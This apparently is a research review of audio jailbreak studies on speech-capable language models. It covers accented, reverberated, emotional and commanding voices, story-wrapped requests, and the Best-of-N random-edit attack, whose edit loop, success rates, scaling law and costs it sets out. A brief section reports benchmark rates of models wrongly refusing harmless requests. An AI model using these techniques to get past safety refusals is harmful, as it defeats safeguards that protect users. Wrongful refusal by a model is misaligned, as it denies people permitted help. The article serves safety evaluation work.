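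Echo raised the success rate for synthetic accents by a similar amount, 8 points on average, but less consistently. For the Korean voices on Qwen2-Audio, the rate fell from 14.0% to 7.9%.

The comparison with US voices is less secure because some of the paper's figures may be wrong. For three of the five models, the paper gives the US voices the same success rate with the echo as with the whisper effect, to within a hundredth of a percentage point. MERaLiON also has 44.04% for both room and railway reverberation. These matches may be coincidences or copying errors. If the echo figures for the US voices are wrong, the apparent effect of accent could shrink or disappear. A new test could easily check this, and it would be more useful than another test of guitar reverberation because speakerphones and video calls often produce echoes.

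### The whisper effect

The whisper effect, which is closer to muffling than to whispering, was the weakest of the five edits. It added 0.1 points for the US voices, 1.1 for the natural accents and 2.7 for the synthetic ones. The Korean voices had the largest average increase, from 13.1% to 21.3%.

The paper's text gives a much larger increase of 20.77 points for the Korean voices. This looks like a mistake, because the full table shows an average increase of 8.2 points and a maximum of 14.12 on any single model. Another entry, for the Arabic voices on DiVA, is inconsistent. It lists a success rate of 0.75% and a fall of 0.63 points, but the unedited rate was 18.88%, so the fall should be 18.13 points if the other two figures are right.

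On Qwen2-Audio, the effect slightly lowered the success rate for the US voices, from 1.9% to 1.4%, but Qian and Li's whispering voice raised the success rate sharply on the same model.

### Could the models still make out the request?

Whisper's word error rate for the Kenyan voice with room reverberation was 1.01, so it made about as many errors as there were words. The 61.25% success rate on MERaLiON therefore comes from recordings that a good recogniser largely failed to transcribe.

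The average word error rate may exaggerate how bad the recordings were. With the whisper effect, the Kenyan voice had a rate of 3.46, while the other five natural accents averaged 0.11. A rate of 3.46 is possible only if the transcript contains many words that nobody spoke. The speech recogniser Whisper is known to invent words, and *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), a comparison of speech recognisers, advises against using Whisper-large-v3 on accented speech without some protection against this. A few transcripts with many invented words can push an average above 1 even when most transcripts are usable, so a median would have been more informative.

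Roh and colleagues point out that the edits with the highest word error rates also tend to have the highest success rates, but in their results success stops climbing once the word error rate nears about a third. For natural accents, guitar reverberation had less than half the word error rate of room reverberation and still succeeded slightly more often. One possible explanation is that a model that misses some of the words may miss the one that would have made it refuse, but still recognize enough to give a harmful answer, while a model that misses most of the words has less to respond to. Testing this guess would require comparing individual answers with the words each model recognized.

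In slides for a 2025 conference talk, Roh and colleagues respond to the objection that the edited speech was unintelligible. They argue that if the models hadn't understood the requests, the answers would have been off topic and Llama Guard 3 would have marked them safe. This is a good argument that the models understood at least some of what was said, but a model could still have misheard part of a request and given a harmful answer to a somewhat different one.

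Their other reply is weaker. They say that models still answered 67.4% of harmless questions correctly with the edits applied, averaged over five languages other than English. In the paper, 67.4% is the average for all six languages, including English. The table with that number lists no edits, and the paper describes the questions as "clean and safe". The models answered 90.4% of the English questions correctly, but that doesn't show how well they understood English with heavy reverberation.

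### Real speakers and other accent tests

Research with real accented speakers has found much smaller effects. In *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) recorded 5 native and 13 non-native English speakers. Each participant read a harmful or stereotyped statement aloud in English and typed a short question to go with it, such as one asking for advice on how to do the thing described. The team sent these pairs to eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-realtime-2 and Qwen3-Omni.

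GPT-5.5 graded each answer, from best to worst, as safe, safe by accident, controversial or unsafe. "Safe by accident" means the tested model misunderstood the request and gave a harmless answer to something else. The researchers then tested whether answers to non-native speakers got worse grades.

In five of the eight models, the difference between answers to native and non-native speakers was negligible or not statistically significant. Gemma 4 and Voxtral showed small effects. GPT-realtime-2 showed a medium one, with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.35. This means that if we randomly pick one answer to a non-native speaker and one to a native speaker, the answer to the non-native speaker is worse 35 percentage points more often than it is better.

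Most of the gap for GPT-realtime-2 came from answers that were safe by accident. The model understood non-native speakers less well, which is a real problem for them but a different one from a jailbreak.

The comparison is also rough. With only five native speakers, one unusual voice or bad microphone could affect the result, and the 13 others don't represent any particular accent. About a third of the statements were stereotypes, which models handle differently from requests for dangerous help. Because part of each request was typed, the models had less speech to mishear than in Roh and colleagues' test.

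*VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested harmless requests with a much larger group of speakers. It used recordings of 406 people who speak English as a second language, all reading the same paragraph. Their first languages were Spanish, Arabic, Mandarin, French, Korean and Russian. Twelve models received the recordings and carried out tasks such as suggesting hobbies for the speaker or writing a short story.

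To see whether accent changed the content of the answers, the team compared how often each answer appeared for each group of speakers. Slightly simplified, the difference for one group is

difference = ½ × sum over all answers of | share in this group − average share across groups |

They averaged this over the groups and rescaled it so that 0 means identical answers and 100 means no overlap. They then shuffled the speakers among the groups 10,000 times to see how large the score would be by chance. In 19 of the 60 combinations of model and task, the score was significantly higher than chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, scored 22 when suggesting hobbies.

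Refusal rates varied much less. Their score never went above 6.6 for any model or task, with speakers grouped by either accent or gender. This suggests that these models don't refuse harmless requests much more often because of how someone speaks. But a model has little reason to refuse a request for hobby ideas, so the experiment can't show whether it would refuse harmful requests equally across speakers.

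Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, did test harmful requests, though with synthetic speech that imitated recordings of speakers with American, English, Irish, Australian, Indian and African accents. This speech should be closer to real accented English than a Japanese voice reading English text. The researchers graded answers on four levels, from a refusal to harmful content without any warning, and compared the grades for the same requests across accents.

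Both models in Roh and colleagues' study responded differently to some accents. In Phi-4-Multimodal, the largest gaps were between the African accents and the English and American ones. In Qwen2-Audio, they were between the Indian accent and the American and Australian ones. Roh and colleagues don't say in their discussion which accents got the more harmful answers, so the gaps could mean that refusals were weaker for African and Indian accents, or that they were stronger. "African" also covers many accents, and the results for Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa differ noticeably once echo is added.

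Imitated accents also had little effect on GPT-4o-Audio, the only commercial model in an earlier test by Cheng and colleagues. The celebrity voices they tried added less than 1.7 points.

### What this means for people with these accents

The evidence gives no good reason to treat accented speech as suspicious. In clean recordings, the Kenyan voice got seven more harmful answers per 2,000 attempts than the US voice. A filter that blocked or questioned people with Kenyan accents would inconvenience a great many ordinary users and prevent very few harmful answers. It would also do little to stop attackers, who could get a similar result by adding reverberation to a US voice.

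Unequal refusals could still hurt the people a model is supposed to protect. If a voice assistant complies more readily with speakers who have a particular accent, someone with that accent who talks to it about suicide is in more danger than someone with another accent who says the same thing. Being misunderstood can also do harm. Savoldi and colleagues would grade an answer about something else as safe by accident, but it would not help the person. This seems to be the more pressing problem for GPT-realtime-2, which misunderstood non-native speakers more often and rarely gave anyone an unsafe answer.

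Users can seldom find out how a model performs in this respect. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed the documentation for 38 speech models. Only 11 had a clearly described safety evaluation, and most of those evaluations covered only English.

Better evidence would require recordings of the same harmful requests by many speakers of each accent, in quiet rooms and in rooms with a natural echo. Such recordings are hard to collect. Half of the 52 researchers who contributed to *RedVox* did not agree to release their recordings publicly, and in a survey afterwards, 61.5% of respondents said they would be uncomfortable releasing recordings of themselves reading harmful content. Many worried that someone might recognise their voice and connect them with the words.

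## Does an emotional or commanding voice change the answer?

In most models that refuse harmful requests well, an emotional voice changes the attack success rate by less than two points when the words stay the same. A few combinations of model and voice change it much more. Intense anger raised the rate about fivefold on MiniCPM-o-2.6, and emotional voices had a similar effect on Ultravox. A commanding voice made no measurable difference to GPT-4o. For Qwen2-Audio, the published results conflict so sharply that emotion alone can't explain them.

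### Six emotions at three intensities

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the largest test in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*. They had CosyVoice 2, an open speech synthesizer, read all 520 AdvBench requests in six tones. For each recording, the synthesizer imitated a clip from CREMA-D, a collection of clips of actors expressing labelled emotions. It read each request once in a neutral voice, and at low, medium and high intensity in angry, disgusted, fearful, happy and sad voices, producing 8,320 recordings.

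At least three listeners checked each recording and labelled its emotion and intensity. If they disagreed, the team generated the recording again. Ten models then received the recordings with a typed instruction to respond to the speech, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer followed the request and was harmful.

The table gives the attack success rate for each emotion, averaged over the three intensities. "Typed" means the model received the request as text.

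| Model | Typed | Neutral | Angry | Disgusted | Fearful | Happy | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 2.3% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 3.1% | 2.6% | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.4% | 3.1% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 4.0% | 2.8% |
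| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 1.2% | 3.3% | 8.0% | 5.6% | 4.6% | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| SpeechGPT | 19.0% | 17.5% | 12.8% | 14.9% | 14.4% | 14.5% | 16.3% |
| SALMONN-7B | 23.7% | 34.2% | 22.3% | 28.1% | 21.7% | 32.2% | 30.2% |
| Typhoon-audio | 45.2% | 64.0% | 71.8% | 67.8% | 67.5% | 68.8% | 69.3% |
| SALMONN-13B | 48.5% | 72.9% | 70.8% | 81.0% | 72.9% | 71.2% | 72.6% |

The most effective emotion varied by model, and for SpeechGPT and SALMONN-7B the neutral voice got the most harmful answers. In the first five models, the rate for every emotion was within 1.8 points of the neutral rate. MiniCPM-o-2.6 is the exception among the models that usually refuse, and nearly all of its increase came with intense anger, which succeeded with 88 of the 520 requests, compared with 17 for the neutral voice and 19 for moderate anger. Pitch may be part of the reason, because angry speech is often higher in pitch, and raising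 the pitch of a finished recording also affected this model more than most in Cheng and colleagues' test.

The changes in SALMONN-7B are also large, but they show that refusal counts can be a poor measure of harm. With the angry voice, the share of answers containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 17% to 9%, but the share of harmful answers also fell, from 34% to 22%. Perhaps the model understood fewer of the angry requests and gave more useless answers.

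Speaking pace also varied with emotion. The disgusted recordings averaged 8.4 seconds and the neutral ones 7.4, so the high rate for disgust in SALMONN-13B could partly reflect slower speech.

Feng and colleagues also tested intensity, using the emotion with the highest success rate in each model. They conclude that medium intensity often poses the greatest risk. It had the highest success rate in five of the ten models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, where disgust succeeded 6.2% of the time at medium intensity, 3.3% at mild and 5.0% at strong. But in those five models, medium led the next level by only 1 to 17 requests out of 520. If intensity made no difference, medium would still come first in at least five of the nine models without a tie about one time in seven.

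The two largest effects of intensity don't fit the conclusion either. MiniCPM-o-2.6 complied most with strong anger, and SALMONN-13B complied least with moderate disgust (72%, against 88% for mild and 83% for strong). A safer conclusion is that a stronger emotion isn't always more effective, and that a test using only exaggerated voices could miss something.

### Emotion, age and sex with the words unchanged

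Li, Zhou and colleagues reported larger effects in *StyleBreak* (2025). Much of their paper concerns an attack that also rewrites the request and learns which voice to try, but one set of experiments keeps the original wording. For these, they converted 200 AdvBench requests to speech with the same synthesizer as Feng and colleagues, using reference clips from another speech collection, GigaSpeech. They ran each test five times on Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni, MERaLiON and Ultravox, and used a small text classifier based on RoBERTa to determine whether the model had directly answered the request.

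Emotional voices raised the attack success rate by 9.1 points on average. Ultravox was the most sensitive. Its success rate rose to 4.6 to 6.8 times its plain rate, depending on the emotion. In a separate set of 50 requests, its plain rate was 4%. If the plain rate was similar here, emotion raised it to about 18% to 27%, and the other three models' rates rose by an average of roughly 4 to 7 points.

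The Ultravox result may be too high, because the model may have agreed to help more often than it actually helped. When Li and colleagues ran their full attack on Ultravox, they noticed that the model often began its response agreeably but gave no explicit harmful content. A classifier that looks for direct answers could count some of these responses as successes.

Age and sex mattered about as much as emotion in this study. Jailbreaks in elderly voices succeeded 13.3 points more often than those in child voices, and jailbreaks in male voices 8.3 points more often than those in female voices. Both differences had the same direction in all four models. Qwen2-Audio was the least affected and Ultravox the most.

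Results on pitch alone don't support the paper's explanation that models resist higher-pitched voices better. Lowering the pitch of finished recordings by eight semitones reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen2-Audio in Cheng and colleagues' test, and Hughes and colleagues found no pattern for pitch in the models they tried. Synthetic child and elderly voices differ in clarity, rhythm and timbre as well as pitch. A model might also be right to answer a child more cautiously, although *ParaBridge* (2026) found that a newer model, Qwen3-Omni, largely ignored signs that the speaker was a child unless it had extra instructions or training.

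*Safety for Whom?* (2026) more recently tested one of the same models, Qwen2.5-Omni, and found no statistically significant effect of the speaker's age or sex. It gave the model 290 questions about videos, each in five synthetic voices: a girl, a boy, two women and a man. Results for the man and one of the women differed significantly at first, but not after a correction for comparing ten pairs of voices. The experiment makes a general weakness to male voices less likely, but it doesn't directly overturn the StyleBreak result, because its questions were unlike AdvBench requests and its measure also counted some failures unrelated to safety.

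### A commanding voice without a jailbreak prompt

In *Now You Hear Me*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied whether models give in to an authoritative voice, as people sometimes do. Their main attack puts a harmful request inside a story, which a synthesizer reads persuasively. As a control, they had the synthesizer read the request without the story, either normally or in a firm, commanding voice.

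GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 5% of the typed requests, 6% of the normal recordings and 6% of the commanding ones. The paper reports that when only the tone changed, the rate of harmful answers stayed below 10% in every model tested, but it gives exact rates only for GPT-4o. It doesn't state the number of requests, but if there were 100, the gap between text and speech would be one request.

A second comparison used an urgent voice on requests from JailbreakBench, another public set. The attack success rate rose from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o Realtime and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. If the comparison used all 300 requests in the team's version of the set, that would be about two more harmful answers from GPT-4o Realtime and four more from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

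Yu and colleagues draw opposite conclusions from these two tests. In the main text, they take the rise on JailbreakBench as evidence that delivery alone can act as an attack. In the appendix, they conclude that tone alone is not enough to overcome modern models' refusals, which fits the data better.

### Why the studies disagree

Qian and Li, who found large effects from fast and whispering voices on Qwen2-Audio, also tested emotion. With the same words and speaker, a panicked voice succeeded on 38 of 95 requests and an angry voice on 35, compared with 4 for the neutral voice. The next table compares their results with those of the other three studies. "Changed voice" covers emotional and commanding voices, and the Ultravox figures depend on the 4% plain rate assumed above.

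| Study | Model | Requests | Synthesizer | Judge | Plain voice | Changed voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2-Audio | 520 | CosyVoice 2 | GPT-4o | 1.5% | 1.2–2.8% |
| Feng and colleagues | MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 520 | CosyVoice 2 | GPT-4o | 3.3% | 3.1–8.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Ultravox | 200 | CosyVoice 2 | RoBERTa classifier | about 4% | about 18–27% |
| Yu and colleagues | GPT-4o | not stated | GPT-4o mini TTS | GPT-4o | 6% | 6% |
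| Qian and Li | Qwen2-Audio | 95 | Microsoft Azure | two of three judges | 4.2% | 31–40% |

Some of the disagreement is simply a matter of different models. Nothing in Yu and colleagues' result for GPT-4o contradicts a large effect on Ultravox, and neither model appears in Feng and colleagues' test. Even Qian and Li found much less on GPT-4o, where at least one of six voices succeeded with 15 of 95 requests. A single neutral recording succeeded about 2.1% of the time. Six independent tries at that rate would succeed with 12% of requests even if tone made no difference, so most of the 15.8% could come from having more tries. (Repeated tries on the same request tend to agree, which would make the expected figure lower than 12%.)

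The results for Qwen2-Audio are harder to explain. Angry requests succeeded 37% of the time in one study and 1.2% in Feng and colleagues' test. A difference in judging doesn't explain the gap, because 97% of the model's answers to angry requests in the latter test contained a stock refusal phrase. Even a lenient judge would have found few successes.

The set-up around the recording probably matters. Feng et al. and Li et al. both used AdvBench requests and CosyVoice 2, yet Qwen2-Audio answered plain recordings without a stock refusal phrase 7% of the time in Feng et al.'s study and 58% in Li et al.'s. The studies used different typed instructions with the audio, and they may have used different lists of refusal phrases. If the instructions already bring a model close to complying, a change of voice may also be more likely to make it comply.

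The synthesizer could also matter. When Li and colleagues switched from CosyVoice 2 to VoxInstruct, the success rate of plain requests against Qwen2-Audio fell from 10% to zero. With only about 50 requests, this could be chance, but the drop is as large as the average effect of emotion in their study. Qian and Li used a third synthesizer, and the way it renders altered voices could partly explain why all five of theirs were so effective.

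Qian and Li had three people record 20 requests each. The requests succeeded in 25 of 60 recordings when the speakers were coached to sound panicked, and in 19 of 60 when they used a commanding voice. Qian and Li don't report how often the same people succeeded in a neutral voice, so we can't tell how much the acting contributed.

### What a difference of a few points can mean

Suppose that two voices have the same true success rate p, and that a study sends n requests in each voice. If the results are independent, the measured rates will differ by less than this margin about 95% of the time:

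margin = 1.96 × √( 2 × p × (1 − p) / n )

With a true rate of 5%, the margin is about 8.5 points for 50 requests, 6 for 100, 4 for 200 and a little under 3 for 520. Yu and colleagues' control therefore rules out a jump to 40% on GPT-4o, but if it used 100 requests, it could easily have missed a five-point rise. The small differences between emotions in the safer models Feng and colleagues tested are also within the margin. The effects of intense anger on MiniCPM-o-2.6 and of emotion on Ultravox are well outside it.

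Li and colleagues ran each test five times, which averages out some of the randomness in a model's answers. Repetition doesn't reduce the error that comes from including unusual requests, so the sample size is still 200 requests rather than 1,000.

A better method compares the two voices on each request, since both read the same set. It ignores requests where the outcomes match and counts those that succeed in only one voice, as *Safety for Whom?* did. Suppose five requests succeed only in the angry voice and one succeeds only in the neutral voice. If the voice made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still happen 22% of the time. A split of six to none would happen 3% of the time. Publishing these counts would add one line to a table and make small effects much easier to interpret.

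Feng and colleagues tested five emotions on ten models, so some of their highest rates are probably partly due to luck. Retesting each model with new recordings of the emotion that produced its highest rate could check this. The models always chose the most likely next word, which removes randomness from their answers, but the recordings still differ in small ways unrelated to emotion. A second neutral recording of every request would have shown how much those differences matter.

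### Tone of voice and persuasive wording

Persuasive wording changes the request by adding a reason, a plea or a story, and it also works in writing. Attacks often combine it with a change of tone, but the wording usually accounts for most of the effect.

Typing the altered request is a simple way to separate the effect of its wording from the effect of the voice. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite requests in an emotional style, the typed versions succeeded 4% to 12% of the time across their four models, compared with 0% to 1.5% for the originals. Reading the rewritten requests aloud in varied voices raised the success rate by a further 14.6 percentage points on MERaLiON and 9.4 on Ultravox, but only 2.6 on Qwen2.5-Omni and 1.9 on Qwen2-Audio. These voices varied in age and sex as well as emotion.

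Wrapping a request in a story has a much larger effect. In Yu and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4o Realtime gave harmful answers to 44% of typed AdvBench requests wrapped in a story, while GPT-4o did so for 5% of plain typed requests. When the stories were read aloud, the rate was 48% in a neutral voice and 54% in a commanding one. (A summary table lists 58% for the commanding voice, but the detailed results show that this figure is for another style.) The commanding voice added 13 points on JailbreakBench and nothing on a third set of requests. So tone may help an attack that already works about half the time, though it barely affects plain requests.

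The paper's headline 98% success rate on Gemini 2.0 Flash comes from adding vocal styles to an attack that rewrites each request over 30 rounds. That attack already succeeded 90% of the time without them. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, rewriting requests as stories raised the average success rate across ten open models from 7% to 38%. That paper's separate test of voices mixes emotion with accent, age and language, so it can't isolate the effect of emotion.

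Qian and Li reached the opposite conclusion about Qwen2-Audio. Emotional wording in a flat voice succeeded with 11 of 95 requests, and the original wording in an emotional voice succeeded with 44. But 44 is also the number of requests that succeeded with at least one of their six voices, so the emotional-voice figure appears to allow several tries per request. The panicked voice alone, with one try per request, succeeded with 38. That is still far more than the 11 for emotional wording, but it depends on the same unusually large voice effect that Feng and colleagues didn't find.

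Emotional wording can also make a model less helpful. *EmoRSS* (2026) found that adding emotional language to harmless text requests could lead a model to offer reassurance without answering the question.

### Harmless requests in an emotional voice

Tone can also affect wrongful refusals, but the direction depends on the model. *AOR-Bench* (2026) used harmless requests that seem harmful, and changed the voice while keeping the words and background the same. Gemini 2.5 wrongly refused 65.8% of them in a neutral voice, 67.3% in a fearful one and 68.5% in a happy one. Qwen3-Omni refused fewer in the emotional voices, about 45% in each, compared with 49.8% in a neutral voice.

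The speaker's sex made a somewhat larger difference. Qwen3-Omni wrongly refused 49.8% of these requests from male voices and 41.8% from female ones, and MiMo-V2-Omni showed a similar gap. These results don't fit the idea that male voices generally make models more compliant, which the StyleBreak results might suggest.

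## What happens when an attacker tries thousands of random edits?

With enough tries, random edits get a harmful answer to most requests, even from models that resist almost all of the individual edits. When Hughes and colleagues allowed up to 7,200 tries per request, their Best-of-N attack succeeded on 59% of requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro and 87% of requests to DiVA. The success rate rises slowly and fairly predictably with the number of tries, so researchers can use a short test to forecast the result of a longer one. All four audio models in that experiment date from 2024, and the published audio tests on newer models use far fewer tries.

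### The algorithm

Best-of-N starts from one recording of a harmful request and repeats a short loop:

1. Draw six random numbers, which set the speed, pitch, background speech, background noise, volume and background music.
2. Apply the six edits to the original recording, in that order.
3. Send the edited recording to the model.
4. Have a judge grade the answer.
5. Stop if the judge finds the answer harmful. Otherwise, go back to step 1, up to N times.

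The attack doesn't learn from its failures, because each round starts again from the original recording.

The edits can change speed from about a third of normal to three times normal, and pitch by up to 20 semitones in either direction. The random values follow a bell curve, and only about one draw in 16,000 falls outside these ranges. About two draws in three keep the speed within 30% of normal, and about two in three keep the pitch within five semitones. The background speech, noise and music always come from the same three files, and only their loudness changes.

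### Success rates

The 159 requests came from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and voice actors read them aloud. Hughes and colleagues ran the attack on two Gemini models, on DiVA, and on OpenAI's Realtime API, the service behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. They turned off Google's optional safety filter, as they had in their tests of single edits.

"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" also tests the attack on typed requests with random typos and capital letters, and on pictures of the text in random fonts and colours. The table gives the attack success rate after 7,200 tries for each kind of input.

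| Model | Spoken | Typed | Picture of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59% | 48% | 25% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71% | 61% | 46% |
| GPT-4o (Realtime API for speech) | 71% | 87% | 56% |
| DiVA | 87% | not tested | not tested |

Both Gemini models were most vulnerable to spoken requests, but GPT-4o gave more harmful answers to typed requests. So the attack doesn't depend on a flaw that only audio models have.

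The GPT-4o audio result is less certain than the others. The paper gives it as 72% in the introduction and 71% in the results section, which may just be rounding. More importantly, a footnote to the single-edit tests says that rate limits restricted the GPT-4o audio results to 74 of the 159 requests. It isn't clear whether this also applies to Best-of-N. If it does, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points instead of 7.

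The bar for success was also fairly low. The models could write only 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and partial information counted. Hughes and colleagues still describe most of the successful answers as comprehensive.

The judge's mistakes matter more in long runs. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it will almost certainly flag at least one in 7,200 tries. Hughes and colleagues therefore discarded answers of 50 words or fewer and answers that only restated the request, then read the remaining flagged answers themselves. But the attack had already stopped at the flagged answer, so a request with a false alarm counted as a failure even if it had thousands of tries left, and the true success rates could be somewhat higher.

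### Random edits compared with plain repetition

Models choose their words partly at random, so re-querying with an unedited recording can also produce a harmful answer eventually. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)^N

because the attack fails only if all N tries fail. With p at 0.1%, 100 tries have about a 10% chance of success and 7,200 tries have a 99.9% chance.

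To measure how much repetition alone helps, Hughes and colleagues sent each unedited recording 500 times. 500 tries with random edits succeeded 3 times as often on GPT-4o and 4.75 times as often on Gemini 1.5 Pro. In a shorter test that kept the edits the same on every try, the success rate still rose, but much more slowly than with new random edits each time.

Their explanation is that random edits make the model's answers more varied. Variety helps only if it raises p, the formula's average chance of success per try. Suppose a model never answers a certain request in a plain recording, but one random edit in 1,000 gives it a 50% chance of answering. Repeating the plain recording would never work, but random edits would succeed once in 2,000 tries on average, giving an attacker with 7,200 tries a 97% chance of at least one success.

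This would also explain why single edits look harmless. An attacker with one try at that request would almost always fail, and so would a researcher who tested twenty edits once each. Even recordings that had already worked got another harmful answer only 15% of the time on average when played again.

The attack's success depends partly on the model's own randomness. Hughes and colleagues repeated the attack at temperature 0, a setting at which the model nearly always picks the most likely next word. The attack still worked, but it lost more of its success on audio than on text or images. The researchers suspect that audio systems filter incoming sound heavily, which removes some of the variation the edits add.

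### How success grows with the number of tries

Across models and kinds of input, the attack success rate roughly followed a power law:

−log( success rate ) = a × N^(−b)

Here log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. The left side is zero when every request succeeds and grows as the success rate falls. Each tenfold increase in the number of tries shrinks it by the same factor, 10^(−b).

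Two data points are enough for a forecast. Hughes and colleagues don't list audio success rates for intermediate numbers of tries, but they do for typed requests. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 11.1% of typed requests succeeded within 100 tries and 29.6% within 1,000.

- At 100 tries, −log(0.111) is 2.20.
- At 1,000 tries, −log(0.296) is 1.22, which is 0.555 times as large. That makes b about 0.26 and a about 7.1.
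- At 10,000 tries, the law predicts 1.22 × 0.555 = 0.68, and a success rate of e^(−0.68), or about 51%.

The measured rate was 49.7%. This example is a little easier than a real forecast, because the rates for 100 and 1,000 tries come from the same long run as the final result.

Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to the first 1,000 tries and used it to predict the final success rate, after 7,200 tries for audio and images and 10,000 for text. The average error was 2.5 percentage points for audio, 4.4 for text and 6.3 for images. Forecasts for the most vulnerable models tended to be too low, because the method assumed that any request that had not succeeded after 1,000 tries would never succeed.

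The law also implies steeply diminishing returns. With the constants above, a 90% success rate on Gemini 1.5 Pro would take around 14 million tries per request, if the law held that far. Hughes and colleagues suggest that Best-of-N may eventually succeed on any request. This is true only if every request has some chance of success, however small, and a test of 10,000 tries can't show whether every request does.

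A defence could change either constant. With b at 0.26, doubling a alone would force an attacker to make about 15 times as many tries to reach the same success rate. Lowering b would be more valuable, because each further tenfold increase in tries would then help the attacker less. In an online discussion of the paper by Hughes and colleagues, a reader asked whether any defence does this. The reply said that circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts the internal states behind harmful answers, seems to change b slightly for typed attacks.

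### Why success doesn't follow the simple formula

The power law seems to conflict with the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N. If every typed request had the same chance p of succeeding on each try against Gemini 1.5 Pro, the 11.1% success rate at 100 tries would imply that p is 0.12%. The formula would then predict success rates of 69% at 1,000 tries and nearly 100% at 10,000, but the actual rates were 29.6% and 49.7%.

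Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the difference. They used data from the Best-of-N paper, which several of them also worked on. For any one request, success follows the simple formula, and the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. But some requests are much harder than others, and averaging over all requests produces the slower power law.

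Four imaginary requests show how this happens. Each is ten times harder than the one before.

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 7,200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 6.9% |
| **Average of these four** | 2.7% | 18.5% | 43.4% | 64.5% |
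| **Four equal requests with the same average chance** | 2.7% | 24.3% | 93.8% | over 99.9% |

The two bottom rows start out the same. By 1,000 tries, nearly all the equally difficult requests have broken, but fewer than half of the unequal ones have. Among the unequal requests, the easiest breaks early, so further progress depends on the harder ones.

After N tries, the requests still unbroken are mostly those with a chance of success below about 1 in N per try. A true power law with b = 0.3 requires the share of requests below a given chance to halve each time that chance drops tenfold. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law for large N only if the lowest chances have a spread of this kind.

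This also explains why typed attacks on Llama 3 8B were an exception, with a success rate that rose faster than any power law. Every request succeeded within the available tries, so there were no extremely hard requests to slow the rise in the average.

The audio results also show that some requests are harder to jailbreak than others. Hughes and colleagues applied the same 480 random sets of edits to every request and counted how many worked for each. For the human recordings, a request's difficulty on Gemini 1.5 Flash correlated with its difficulty on Gemini 1.5 Pro (correlation of 0.58).

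Both constants therefore depend on the test set as well as the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers may help create the power law by choosing problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. A developer who fits the law to HarmBench can't assume it applies to real attackers' requests.

### Forecasting from 100 tries

Knowing where the law comes from also makes forecasts cheaper. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) (a different group from the one that tested emotional voices) model each request's chance of success as a draw from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. For large numbers of tries, this gives

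failure rate after N tries ≈ failure rate after n tries × (n/N)^α

where n is the number of tries in the short test. The constant α describes how requests are spread near zero. A small α means many nearly unbreakable requests and a slow rise in success. (The paper at one point describes a small α as producing fast growth, which contradicts its own formula.) When success is close to 100%, the failure rate is almost equal to −log(success rate), so this law and the one from Hughes and colleagues nearly coincide.

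Feng and colleagues tested the method on typed attacks, using 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that treats each request's observed success rate as its true chance of success. The simpler method fails because it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 tries will never succeed.

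The errors were larger for random typos and capitals on GPT-4.1-mini, at 3.2 or 6.1 points depending on the judge. Nobody has published a similar check for audio, where noise and pitch changes might produce a different spread of difficulty.

The same experiments show why testing an attack with only one try can be misleading. On GPT-4.1-mini, random typed edits at first succeeded less often than ADV-LLM, an attack that adds text written by a specially trained model. They overtook it by the fifteenth try, and after 1,000 tries they had succeeded with 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. An audio edit that has little effect in a one-try benchmark could likewise be part of a strong attack that uses many tries.

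### Cost, rate limits and monitoring

Cost is not much of an obstacle to typed attacks. At 2024 prices, Hughes and colleagues spent about $9 on a 100-try run that succeeded with 49% of requests on GPT-4o. Reaching 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro took 10,000 tries and about $3,430. With the cheapest models, the judge made up 95% of the cost, so a cheaper judge would save more than a cheaper target model.

Audio is more expensive, though Hughes and colleagues don't give a total. They skipped one follow-up experiment on the Realtime API because of its cost. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, 20 tries with random signal edits took 58 seconds per request, and more than half of that time went to editing the sound. At that pace, 7,200 tries would take nearly six hours per request, but an attacker could run many tries at once.

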